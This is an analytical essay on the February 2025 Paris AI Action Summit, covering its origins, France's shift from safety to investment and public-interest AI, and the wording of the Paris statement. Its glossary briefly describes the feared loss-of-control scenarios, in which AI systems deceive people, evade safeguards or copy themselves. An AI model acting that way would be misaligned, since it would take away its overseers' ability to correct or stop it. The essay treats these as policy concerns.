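# The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025: opportunity, public-interest AI and the dispute over safety

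## The AI summits before Paris and the event of February 2025

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France hosted at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third in a series, after the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and a meeting that South Korea and the UK jointly ran in Seoul in May 2024. Both earlier summits focused mainly on safety. France gave most of the Paris programme to investment, wider access to the technology, jobs, culture, and the electricity that AI consumes. Safety was one subject among several, and people have argued ever since about whether that was a reasonable widening of the agenda or a serious mistake.

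### Some terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code and analysing images. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and adds narrower systems that could also cause harm. Because the definition refers to today's models, the threshold rises as models improve, and a model at the frontier during the Bletchley meeting was no longer there by the time of the Paris summit.

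Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm from AI. People could cause such harm by misusing a model. The ministers who met in Seoul gave the example of a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group build or obtain chemical or biological weapons (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). They also worried about systems that escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission.

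That last worry is about loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described it as one or more general-purpose systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report distinguished "active" cases, where the systems themselves work to undermine human control, from "passive" ones, where people gradually stop exercising it. The 2026 edition has a slightly different definition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This includes cases where people could still regain control, but only with great difficulty or harm. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

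An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The UK announced the first at Bletchley. A year later, nine countries and the European Union linked their institutes, or the nearest equivalent, in an international network to compare testing methods, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Several of these bodies have since changed their names, and the network dropped "safety" from its own name in December 2025.

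An open model (more precisely, an open-weight model) is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. This makes AI cheaper to use and easier to study, and it frees users from dependence on a foreign supplier. The drawback, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is that nobody can take a release back and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Governments had debated open release at Bletchley without settling the question. France had a stake in it because its best-known AI companies, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, had built their reputations on open models and tools.

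### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government called the Bletchley meeting to agree on next steps for developing frontier AI safely. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, accepted a declaration that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible. They also backed a scientific report on AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) and its separate statement on *Safety Testing* (2023) set out this agreement.

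The hosts of the Seoul summit kept safety as a goal and added innovation and inclusivity. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to assess severe risks and publish how they would manage them. Separately, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals on the point at which a model's risks become severe. China attended in person but, judging by the list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, did not join the ministers' statement.

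The companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and the governments hoped to have their proposals on thresholds ready by then. Work agreed in Seoul was therefore still unfinished when the Paris summit began, and no organisation was responsible for making sure it was completed.

### A series without a treaty

Each host of an AI summit chooses the subjects, draws up most of the guest list and puts together a temporary team. The summits have no founding treaty, common budget or permanent secretariat (an office with its own staff). Most regular international summits, such as the annual UN climate conferences, have a secretariat, created by treaty, that convenes the meetings.

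A month before Paris, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) examined this arrangement in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They thought it had worked rather well until then. A government that can shape a summit around its own priorities has a reason to have its head of state back it, which helps to extract commitments from companies and other countries. The drawback is less continuity, because subjects can shift a good deal from one year to the next and work that one host begins may lapse if the next has other interests.

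They proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. A core group of perhaps 16 members, including the US, China and the EU, would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI and set that agenda together. The host would be free to shape a second, more open track on AI in the public interest. Velasco and colleagues credited France with a useful model for bringing more people in, but warned that a very broad agenda could draw the series into disputes that other forums already handle. Bengio was a co-author and several others work at AI safety organisations, so it is not surprising that they want to protect a track for the most advanced AI, but readers need not share their priorities to accept their description of how the series works. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, written from the perspective of civil-society groups trying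 to take part, makes much the same complaint about missing structures and unpredictable hosts.

In their July 2026 update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, even though hosts had volunteered for the years up to 2028. India renamed the event again when it hosted in February 2026, calling it the AI Impact Summit. Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme for Geneva in June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

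A summit also cannot bind anyone. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) credits each meeting with some progress but describes the results as limited and non-binding, with a global treaty on AI "a distant dream". France could therefore redesign the summit without permission from the countries that had attended the earlier ones, but whatever it announced there would depend on the goodwill, or the money, of those who signed up.

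### The week in Paris

Preparations took most of a year. President Emmanuel Macron appointed a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, and five other envoys under her, each with a working group. The groups covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under "trust in AI", along with cybersecurity and the manipulation of information. According to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, more than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations took part in the groups from the summer of 2024, and a steering committee of some 40 countries and international institutions met five times. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives different totals of more than 800 people and some 30 countries and institutions. India belonged to all five groups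 and co-chaired the one on global governance.

The French organisers built a whole "AI Action Week" around the two days of the summit proper:

- On 6 and 7 February, researchers met for a scientific conference on AI and society at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, on the Saclay plateau south of the city.
- The weekend of 8 and 9 February was for culture, with events open to the public on art made with AI, copyright and museums.
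- On 10 February the summit opened at the Grand Palais with a forum for companies, researchers, civil-society groups, artists and officials. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave the opening keynote. In the evening Macron invited heads of state and some leading figures in AI to dinner at the Élysée Palace.
- On 11 February the heads of state and government held their plenary session, also at the Grand Palais, with Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chairs.

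On that last day, businesses, investors and banks attended a separate Business Day at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris. The organisers also planned an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists would work through simulated cyber crises involving AI systems. Around 100 other events accompanied the official programme.

The Paris summit was much larger than the one at Bletchley. It drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Bletchley had brought together 29 governments, counting the EU as one. CSIS says attendance there was capped at 100 people, while the British government reported about 150 representatives. CSIS thought the size of the Paris meeting made agreement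 much harder to reach but suited France's aim of attracting interest and investment.

Laura Caroli, who wrote the CSIS analysis, had the impression that the large crowd was split between two equally lively summits, one for industry and investors and one for everybody else. Participants discussed losing control of frontier systems throughout the week, but mostly away from the main stage, with Bengio appearing at one side event after another.

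### January 2025

Donald Trump returned to the US presidency on 20 January, three weeks before the summit. The next day, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, he announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States. A Chinese company, DeepSeek, had just released R1, an open model that performed close to the best American systems and had reportedly cost far less to build. *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025), a guide that the French start-up news site Maddyness published on opening day, presented R1 as China's response to Stargate. It felt that way in Europe, although R1 came out a day before the Stargate announcement and most people noticed it only the following week.

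Stargate suggested that a country needed enormous sums to stay competitive in AI, but R1 suggested that a latecomer with less money could catch up. The French government, which was looking for investors, could use both ideas. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who attended events that week, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that French ambition, the open-source movement and the shock of DeepSeek had pushed the summit from safety towards opportunity and national self-interest.

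The new American government pushed in the same direction. Vice President JD Vance, on his first foreign trip in office, gave the administration's first public speech devoted to AI. He told the other leaders in Paris that his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned European governments against heavy regulation.

France had chosen to make the summit about more than safety well before the news about Trump and DeepSeek in January 2025. In May 2024, six months before the US election, the leaders at Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France, and the five working groups started that summer. The January news made the French approach look timely and probably raised the stakes for the investment announcements.

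### What Paris produced

The main results were:

- The Paris statement, a non-binding text on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories. China signed; the United States and the United Kingdom did not.
- Current AI, a partnership to pay for public-interest AI (data, models and tools for general benefit, usually open to all), with about $400 million in commitments.
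- The Coalition for Sustainable AI, a voluntary grouping that France launched with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union to limit AI's environmental harm.
- A network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs.
- ROOST, a project to build free, open tools for online safety.
- Pledges of about €109 billion for AI in France. A pledge here is an announced intention to spend, which may or may not rest on a contract, a site or secured finance.
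- InvestAI, a European Commission initiative that added €50 billion to €150 billion in pledges from a group of companies and investors, with part of the money for "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites for training models.

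## How France turned a safety summit into an action summit

Soon after the Bletchley meeting of November 2023, Emmanuel Macron decided to host an AI summit. His special envoy, Anne Bouverot, told French deputies this at a hearing five days before the summit opened (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). When Macron made the decision, a group of experts in Paris co-chaired by Bouverot was already working on a national plan for AI. Their plan contained most of what became the summit's programme.

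### The Commission's report of March 2024

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up this group, the Artificial Intelligence Commission, in September 2023 to help put France at the front of the "AI revolution". Bouverot has a doctorate in AI and chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading Paris university. Her co-chair, Philippe Aghion, is an economist at the Collège de France. They gave their report to Macron on 13 March 2024, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from the French research-data centre CASD.

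The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had fifteen members, including its chairs. Among them were Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, Yann LeCun of Meta, Joëlle Barral of Google, and Martin Tisné, who later became the summit's envoy for public-interest AI. According to the Commission's separate summary, *Our AI* (2024), the members served in a personal capacity, held 600 hearings and made 25 recommendations.

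The full report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), is mostly about the French economy. The commission proposed spending €27 billion over five years, with the largest sums going to chips, public services, health and technology startups, and about 1% to governance of any kind. Investors were putting 20 times as much into AI in the United States as in France, and the commission feared that France would fall permanently behind.

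They discussed the dangers of AI in a chapter called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". They argued that people should be vigilant but not afraid, because today's systems "will not lead to the end of humanity", and recalled that people had once expected the speed of trains to blind passengers. They sorted the real risks into three groups: errors and bias, malicious use, and effects on society as a whole, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. Citing a single study by RAND, an American research organisation, they judged that generative AI did not seem to make a biological or chemical attack any easier than an online search did. They considered an AI that threatened humanity "still hypothetical" and thought it might never arrive, so it could not be the starting and end point of policy. The possibility did justify some vigilance, so they wanted France to be able to evaluate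 the most advanced systems itself.

In this chapter, the members describe the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their footnote cites the earlier open letter asking for a pause in training large models. The error is small, but it may mean that they had not spent long on the argument they were answering.

The Commission expected machines to overtake people in more and more fields. It called gradual progress likely but did not argue for it. This assumption matters because if AI improves gradually, governments have time to notice and correct problems, and less reason to organise policy around the worst case. The Commission also described a bad future in which disinformation weakens democracy, workers find themselves out of place and a few companies take most of the value, but that future did not include people losing control of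 machines.

### Three proposals for the rest of the world

The members counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI, most of them with French participation. None could impose binding rules, and none had the money or standing to govern the technology. So they recommended that France use its summit to found a World AI Organization.

The members proposed giving half the organisation's seats to states and intergovernmental bodies, and the other half to individual representatives in four groups for researchers, companies, private bodies working in the general interest, and local territories. A treaty would let the organisation set binding standards for AI systems, including rules for auditing them. The organisation would also review the state of knowledge, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science, and choose priorities for projects of worldwide benefit.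 The members considered copying air transport, in which airlines have one standard-setting association and governments have another, but rejected the idea because a handful of AI companies would dominate the industry's side.

Alongside the World AI Organization, they wanted an International Fund for Public Interest AI, with about €500 million a year for open AI services, independent research, and innovation in health, science and the environment. They kept the fund separate partly to avoid conflicts of interest between setting rules and handing out money. They also expected the fund's income to come from donors, whereas the organisation's members would pay fixed contributions.

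Under the Commission's third proposal, "1% AI", anyone investing heavily in computing power would commit to making 1% of it available to developing countries. The Commission proposed no tax or penalty to enforce this commitment.

The members budgeted €300 million of French money over five years for this diplomacy. The fund alone would spend €2.5 billion in that time, so they must have expected others to pay nearly all of the cost.

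### "Action"

Bouverot explained the new name on 19 July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), a forum for American officials and AI specialists. Asked whether inclusion was the reason for dropping "safety", she said the word tends to focus attention on risks and so "prevent people from being on the front foot". She explained "action" by saying that two summits had already taken place and people needed to see that governments were "not just meeting to meet". A week later, Axios repeated the message in the headline *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

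One can accept the second of these reasons without the first. A host who was tired of voluntary promises could have tried to turn the safety promises made in Seoul into something firmer. Bouverot thought the way to get from voluntary commitments to real rules was through technical standards and public reporting on how well companies meet them. But in Paris she wanted only a review of companies' existing commitments, with no new ones, and the result she put first was public-interest AI.

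She wanted to be able to tell people in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe that they could take part in AI and others would help them with computing power, data and practical training. She thought a summit about frontier models and red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave) would mean little to most citizens. She preferred to talk about detecting cancers, changing education and dealing with climate change.

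Bouverot also differed from the prevailing view at Bletchley about where the risk lies. She gave the interview on the day a faulty CrowdStrike software update disrupted computers around the world, and the host asked whether the outage worried her. She replied that chatbots were not critical systems, since losing access to one is annoying but does not delay a flight. She said scrutiny should focus on a model's use in a particular industry, such as aviation, under that industry's own procedures. The Commission had taken the same line when it argued against making one French authority, a sort of "AI Safety Office", solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act, the EU's risk-based law on AI. Its members wanted each sector's regulator to learn the subject. This approach makes sense for a faulty medical device but helps less with a general-purpose model that could assist with a weapon, because no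 sector's regulator is responsible for that.

South Korea had dropped "safety" from the summit's title before France did, as Pouget (2024) pointed out in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. Bouverot still said in the French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks," and that one must do as much for the good outcomes. But safety had become a lower priority. Of the three objectives on the French Foreign Ministry's web page for the summit, only the first mentioned it. The objectives were wide access to "independent, safe and reliable" AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective governance that includes more countries.

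### The five tracks

The Commission had also suggested four subjects for international cooperation at the summit: AI for the common good, an open and innovative ecosystem, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. Together with the World AI Organization, which was about governance, these closely match the five tracks that the French organisers adopted. In its press kit, the French government described the tracks and their envoys as follows.

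| Track | Envoy | Who took part | What the group was preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people, who met three times from June 2024 | A global platform for shared data, open models and citizen participation |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, international labour and employers' bodies, researchers and businesses | A network of observatories on AI's effects on work |
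| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Companies, artists and media, among others | A project to spread AI to more languages, countries and small innovators; work on copyright and payment for creators |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, the European Commission, some 50 civil-society organisations and about 30 companies | Shared technical tools and standards; work on cybersecurity, malicious use and manipulated information |
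| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | 70 partners from governments, international organisations, business and civil society | A survey of existing bodies and a framework for coordinating them |

The choice of envoys suggests how the organisers understood each subject. Varza runs Station F, the Paris start-up campus, and Verdier was France's ambassador for digital affairs. Poupard used to head the national cybersecurity agency, so an expert in defending computer systems took over the subject that had filled most of the programme at Bletchley. The environment had no track of its own, and the organisers handled it alongside innovation and culture after collecting the views of more than 150 organisations in 20 countries.

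The steering committee gave the groups general guidelines, and the groups were to build the summit's results with their envoys. The organisers also consulted 800 companies and civil-society organisations and held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended. Several research and civic bodies, including The Future Society and the platform Make.org, ran a public consultation that drew several thousand contributions. The Paris Peace Forum, which organises an annual conference on world problems, chose some 50 public-interest projects from around the world. In November 2024 the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research (2024) publicised a call for "Convergence" challenges, in which researchers and companies proposed unsolved problems that AI might help with. It offered those it selected "significant visibility" during the summit. The government eventually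 counted 35 challenges.

Few international meetings on technology consult so widely, and Bouverot seems to have meant it when she said in July that France was not going to tell the world what to do. The figures show how many people the organisers consulted, but not how much influence any of them had. The Commission's report had already listed the subjects in March, and the groups did not start work until June. Participants could shape what went into a track, but it was rather late to propose different tracks or to argue that one mattered more than the rest.

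### What became of the Commission's proposals

The French government dropped the idea of a World AI Organization. "One single governance initiative is not the answer," it wrote in the press kit, and it proposed to coordinate existing initiatives instead. It gave the example of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which France and Canada had launched in 2020 and whose members were to meet in Paris on 9 February. A review of the French AI strategy, published in December 2024 by the French AI news site ActuIA, had already described GPAI's partnership with the OECD, the Paris-based group of richer economies, as the main international body for governing AI. In March 2024, however, the Commission had considered GPAI and the OECD's work and concluded that the world still had no real governance of AI.

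The idea probably failed because the Commission wanted a treaty, binding standards and seats for companies, and gave France less than a year to lay the foundations. The organisation also needed American consent to have much effect on the leading developers, and that was unlikely before the US election and even less likely after it. The aim was to replace many non-binding initiatives with something that had authority, but the summit added more of them. Only the concern about who gets a say remained. According to the press kit, seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none.

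The public-interest fund survived, at least as a target. At the February hearing, the committee's chairman, Bruno Fuchs, said Bouverot had recently spoken of a foundation with €2.5 billion over five years, which matches the Commission's €500 million a year. When Current AI launched a few days later, it had about $400 million in commitments, less than a sixth of the €2.5 billion.

"1% AI" was dropped, like the organisation. In July Bouverot still put computing power first when she listed the help that countries without an AI industry needed. But the public-interest track described in the press kit offers them data, open models and citizen participation, and no company promises a share of its chips.

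Some of the Commission's smaller proposals were adopted almost unchanged. It had asked for €5 million to study AI's effects on employment and for an international project on the same subject, and the summit produced the network of observatories. The Coalition for Sustainable AI clearly built on its recommendation on environmental transparency and low-impact models. The Commission had also wanted France to be able to evaluate advanced systems, and just before the summit the government announced INESIA, its equivalent of an AI safety institute.

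At the same hearing, Sophia Chikirou, a left-wing deputy, asked Bouverot how many of the 25 recommendations the government had carried out. When she got no answer, she asked again. Bouverot said some had "already" been taken into account in several fields, and she hoped others would follow at the summit or afterwards.

The government dropped the two international proposals that would have burdened the big AI companies, one for binding standards and the other for a share of their computing power. It kept the proposals that people could join voluntarily.

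### Why France wanted the change

Bouverot explained the change as a way to include more people, as well as to get results. She said that representatives of governments, companies and civil society everywhere she went had told her they wanted to take part in AI. Hadrien Pouget, then an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, similarly said that for many countries the biggest worry about AI is missing out on it. Those countries have little to do at a meeting about the dangers of models that only a few American and Chinese companies can build. India also had a substantive role in running the summit.

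The French economy also stood to gain from the summit. Bouverot told the deputies that the summit had a clear economic goal, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and repeated this when one of them asked what concrete result she hoped for. France had already tried to protect its companies during the negotiations on the AI Act, when it joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the rules, arguing that they could kill Mistral and other promising European firms. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), an essay for the website Tech Policy Press, describes France pressing its partners until the last minute and voting for the law only after pushing for amendments. In Pouget's account, France "almost sank" it. The head of Mistral had sat on the Commission whose report became the outline of the summit.

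Mistral was only part of the reason France redesigned the summit. Macron was promoting openness in AI in 2018, five years before the company existed, and French governments had for at least a decade treated open-source software as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers. Mistral gave this existing policy a champion and made it more urgent.

That policy is also behind a third explanation, France's dislike of what Pouget calls the "securitization" of AI by the United States and Britain. He means that the two governments treated advanced AI mainly as a security problem, which leads to controls on who may build it. The French suspected that such controls would protect the leading companies. An executive order by President Biden required American providers of computing power to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Pouget notes that the Commission saw this as a way to slow foreign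 developers, make economic espionage easier and strengthen American dominance. He adds that its members seemed unimpressed by the order's reporting duties for American companies.

The Commission also regretted that talk of existential risk had prevailed at Bletchley. It thought France could offer a middle position between the United States and China, and in February 2025 Bouverot was still speaking of a "third way" based on open, smaller models made for specific uses. Yet in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, France issued a joint declaration on AI with China that dealt with safety and existential risks, according to Neuillé. He sees these inconsistencies as part of Macron's habit of pursuing opposite things *en même temps* (at the same time), such as speaking for Europe while weakening a European law, or courting the emerging powers while relying on American chips and investors. GZERO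 Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) links the summit's new name to second thoughts across Europe about whether early AI laws had harmed competitiveness.

The economic and strategic motives are the best supported, since Bouverot and the Commission stated both plainly and France had acted on them during the AI Act negotiations. Inclusion was probably a sincere motive too, though it also suited a country that needed allies for a position between Washington and Beijing. The loss of "1% AI" is weak evidence that poorer countries mattered less to the organisers than they claimed, because American companies owned most of the computing power and France could not make them share it.

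A simpler reason for the change is that many of the people in charge did not find the catastrophic scenarios convincing. The Commission called them hypothetical, and Bouverot told the deputies that AI was a practical tool and not science fiction. Anyone who believed that would think a summit about catastrophe was a waste, whatever French companies stood to gain. This belief and France's commercial interests both favored the same agenda, so we cannot tell from the agenda which mattered more.

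### Carnegie's advice

Pouget published his article five days after Bouverot's interview. He liked the French position more than most American commentators did, and thought that openness and innovation were more inspiring themes for most countries than future risks. He also thought that it was unfinished, and his advice to Paris had several parts:

- Make the benefits for other countries concrete.
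- Persuade them that France was not simply protecting its own would-be champions.
- Do more than deny the British and American account of the risks, by offering another account and showing that open development deals with those risks better.
- Do not go back on what governments had already agreed, because that would antagonise allies and confuse everyone.

France did best on the first. Current AI had funding, though much less than the Commission had in mind, and a purpose that ministers from countries without an AI company could understand.

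France did little to appear disinterested. It closed the week with a business day at its own start-up campus and €109 billion in investment pledges for France. Some of this was unavoidable, since Macron had to show French voters that the summit had benefited the country, but it made the French case for openness look like a sales pitch to anyone already inclined to see it that way.

The French followed half of the advice on risk. The programme covered concentration of power, disruption at work and the loss of languages and cultures, the examples Pouget had picked out of the Commission's report. The other, harder half was to explain why open development would address the dangers named at Bletchley, including misuse of the most capable models, better than security controls would. The Commission had begun to make this case, arguing that openness helps outsiders inspect systems and build defences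 against malicious use. In its press kit, the government called safety and security central to trust and promised shared tools and standards, but it did not develop the argument further.

France formally kept to the earlier agreements. The trust track continued the work from Bletchley and Seoul, and Macron named both summits in his introduction to the press kit. Even so, the United States and Britain, whose approach France had resisted, did not sign the Paris statement. Pouget had warned about antagonising allies, but the American refusal is poor evidence that he was right, because he was writing about the Biden administration. France had spent a year preparing an alternative to that administration's policy, but Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order by February 2025.

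## What the Paris statement says and who signed it

The governments that signed in Paris agreed to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the Élysée, the French president's office, released on the second day of the summit. The statement is under 800 words long, has six numbered paragraphs and three footnotes, and is not legally binding. The first footnote restricts it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so it does not cover military systems.

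### Priorities and projects

The signatories begin with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the need to bridge "digital divides", the gaps between those who have access to technology and those who do not. They then affirm six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce those divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- conditions in which innovation can thrive without a few companies dominating the market
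- uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- more international cooperation, so that governments coordinate their governance of AI

These priorities are hard to object to, partly because the signatories do not rank them or explain what to do when two conflict. The second priority includes both openness and safety, although governments had already disagreed at Bletchley about whether developers should release the most capable models openly. The text does lean towards openness, since the signatories promise solutions "focusing on open AI models" in the first paragraph.

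The statement then lists three projects "to deliver on these priorities". The largest is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which became known as Current AI. It is meant to support existing public and private projects and reduce fragmentation among them by helping with data, models, auditing, computing power, training and finance. A footnote names nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The statement does not include a budget for the platform.

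The second item is a discussion of AI and energy, which the signatories describe as the first at any of the summits. They link it to investment in sustainable systems and a new observatory at the International Energy Agency. The claim to be first is slightly overstated, because ministers in Seoul had already encouraged developers to consider their energy use and try low-power chips, according to the text published by the Australian government. The Paris discussion was probably new in its format, which included companies and civil society.

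The third is a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, training and working conditions. Australia joined the network, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes it as a voluntary platform for dialogue, sharing knowledge and building skills.

### What the signatories promised

In the first paragraph, the signatories declare that they have "launched concrete actions". "Launched" is the strongest verb in the text, but they use it for only one of the three projects, the public-interest platform. They say that "founding members" launched it. There were nine of these countries, and the other signatories took on no duty to join or fund the platform.

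The signatories as a group say "we will" only once, near the end, when they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on AI transparency. They commit only to continuing this work, and it would be hard to tell whether a government had broken that commitment, because the text does not identify the work or set a date for finishing it.

A third commitment is more specific. Participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, and to align their governance efforts to avoid duplication. One could check whether the UN set up the two bodies, but UN members had already agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital technology.

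Most of the statement's other verbs carry no commitment. The signatories "recognize the need" for dialogue on governance and "underline the need" for a "global reflection" on safety, human rights, gender equality, intellectual property and several other matters. They "take notes" of discussions elsewhere, "have discussed" energy, "commend" the earlier summits and "look forward to" later meetings.

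The English statement leaves unclear whether the signatories are creating a network of observatories or only saying that one would be useful. They recognise a need for more shared knowledge "though the creation of network of Observatories", where "though" must be a slip for "through". The French version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is firmer, because in it they recognise the need to improve their knowledge *en créant* (by creating) the network. In the French, their discussion of energy also led them to "create" an observatory, where the English has them "welcoming" one. According to a note at the end, the French is a translation, so the weaker English wording is the original.

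The English version of the third priority shows another sign of haste. It has the phrase "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development", which reads as if concentration drives recovery. In the French version, innovation is clearly meant to drive it.

Summit texts normally use weak verbs, and neither of the earlier declarations was binding. But governments "resolve" to act at several points in the Bletchley declaration, and the ministers in Seoul attached a date to their main plan on severe risks.

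### Safety in the three sets of texts

The Paris signatories deal with safety mainly in the three sentences of their fifth paragraph. The first links the benefits of AI to progress on "Trust and Safety". In the second, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to international cooperation on safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The third is the promise about information integrity and transparency. The table compares this paragraph with the Bletchley Declaration and the texts that leaders and ministers agreed in Seoul.

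| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | "Intentional misuse", with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help for non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons | No mention |
| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Models that evade human oversight, deceive people or copy themselves | No mention |
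| Developers' duties | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | A "particular responsibility", with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments named | Unnamed "voluntary commitments" |
| Work for governments | Policies based on risk, tools for safety testing, public research | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit; shared testing methods | Continued work on information integrity and transparency |
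| Scientific advice | A network of research on frontier safety | The final *International AI Safety Report*, due before Paris | A UN scientific panel |

The word "frontier" does not appear in the Paris statement. "Risks" appears once, in a reference to information integrity, whereas "risk" or "risks" appears more than fifteen times in the Bletchley Declaration. The final *International AI Safety Report* came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit, but the signatories do not mention it, the AI safety institutes or the thresholds for severe risk.

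Disinformation, the one risk they name, was a lesser worry at Bletchley, where governments listed it among the dangers that frontier systems might "amplify". It is a real problem, including for countries with no AI industry of their own, but it is much less severe than the catastrophic harm that the Bletchley declaration also mentions.

The need for agreement among a larger group of countries does little to explain why the Paris statement was milder. Twenty-two of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration also signed in Paris, among them China, India, Brazil and Kenya, so they had accepted the stronger language 15 months before. They did not withdraw it either. The Australian department, for example, presents the Paris statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul, and Australia continued to work on the safety institutes, the scientific report and the company commitments through the summit's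 trust track. A government could sign in Paris without retracting what it had said about catastrophic risk or having to repeat it.

### The draft and the European Union's approval

In the week before the summit, *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduced a full draft dated 30 January. The draft's safety paragraph is identical to the final one, so the silence was not a last-minute concession. AI safety experts immediately condemned the draft as a wasted opportunity, but the organisers did not take up their criticisms.

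The organisers changed almost nothing in the draft. They replaced "XX countries" with "over 100 countries" and numbered the paragraphs. The published version also has three footnotes, on civil uses, the nine founding members and the World Summit on the Information Society (a UN process on digital policy). The rest of the English text is identical.

It seems unlikely that the French had cut the references to severe risk earlier in the hope of winning over the Trump administration, since they would then hardly have kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title. The timing does not rule it out, because the administration had taken office ten days before the date on the draft.

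One sentence changed for a while, which became known because the European Union had to approve the text. The EU follows a formal procedure even for statements with no legal force. In November 2024 the European Commission told member states that it intended to endorse the summit's outcome as a "non-binding instrument", and on 2 December national ministers authorised it to negotiate. The Commission discussed drafts with national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted a final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). Member states voted in writing. After two extensions, the vote closed on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

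Italy attached a reservation four days before the summit opened. It wanted to decide later whether to join the public-interest AI platform, the summit's most concrete result, because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

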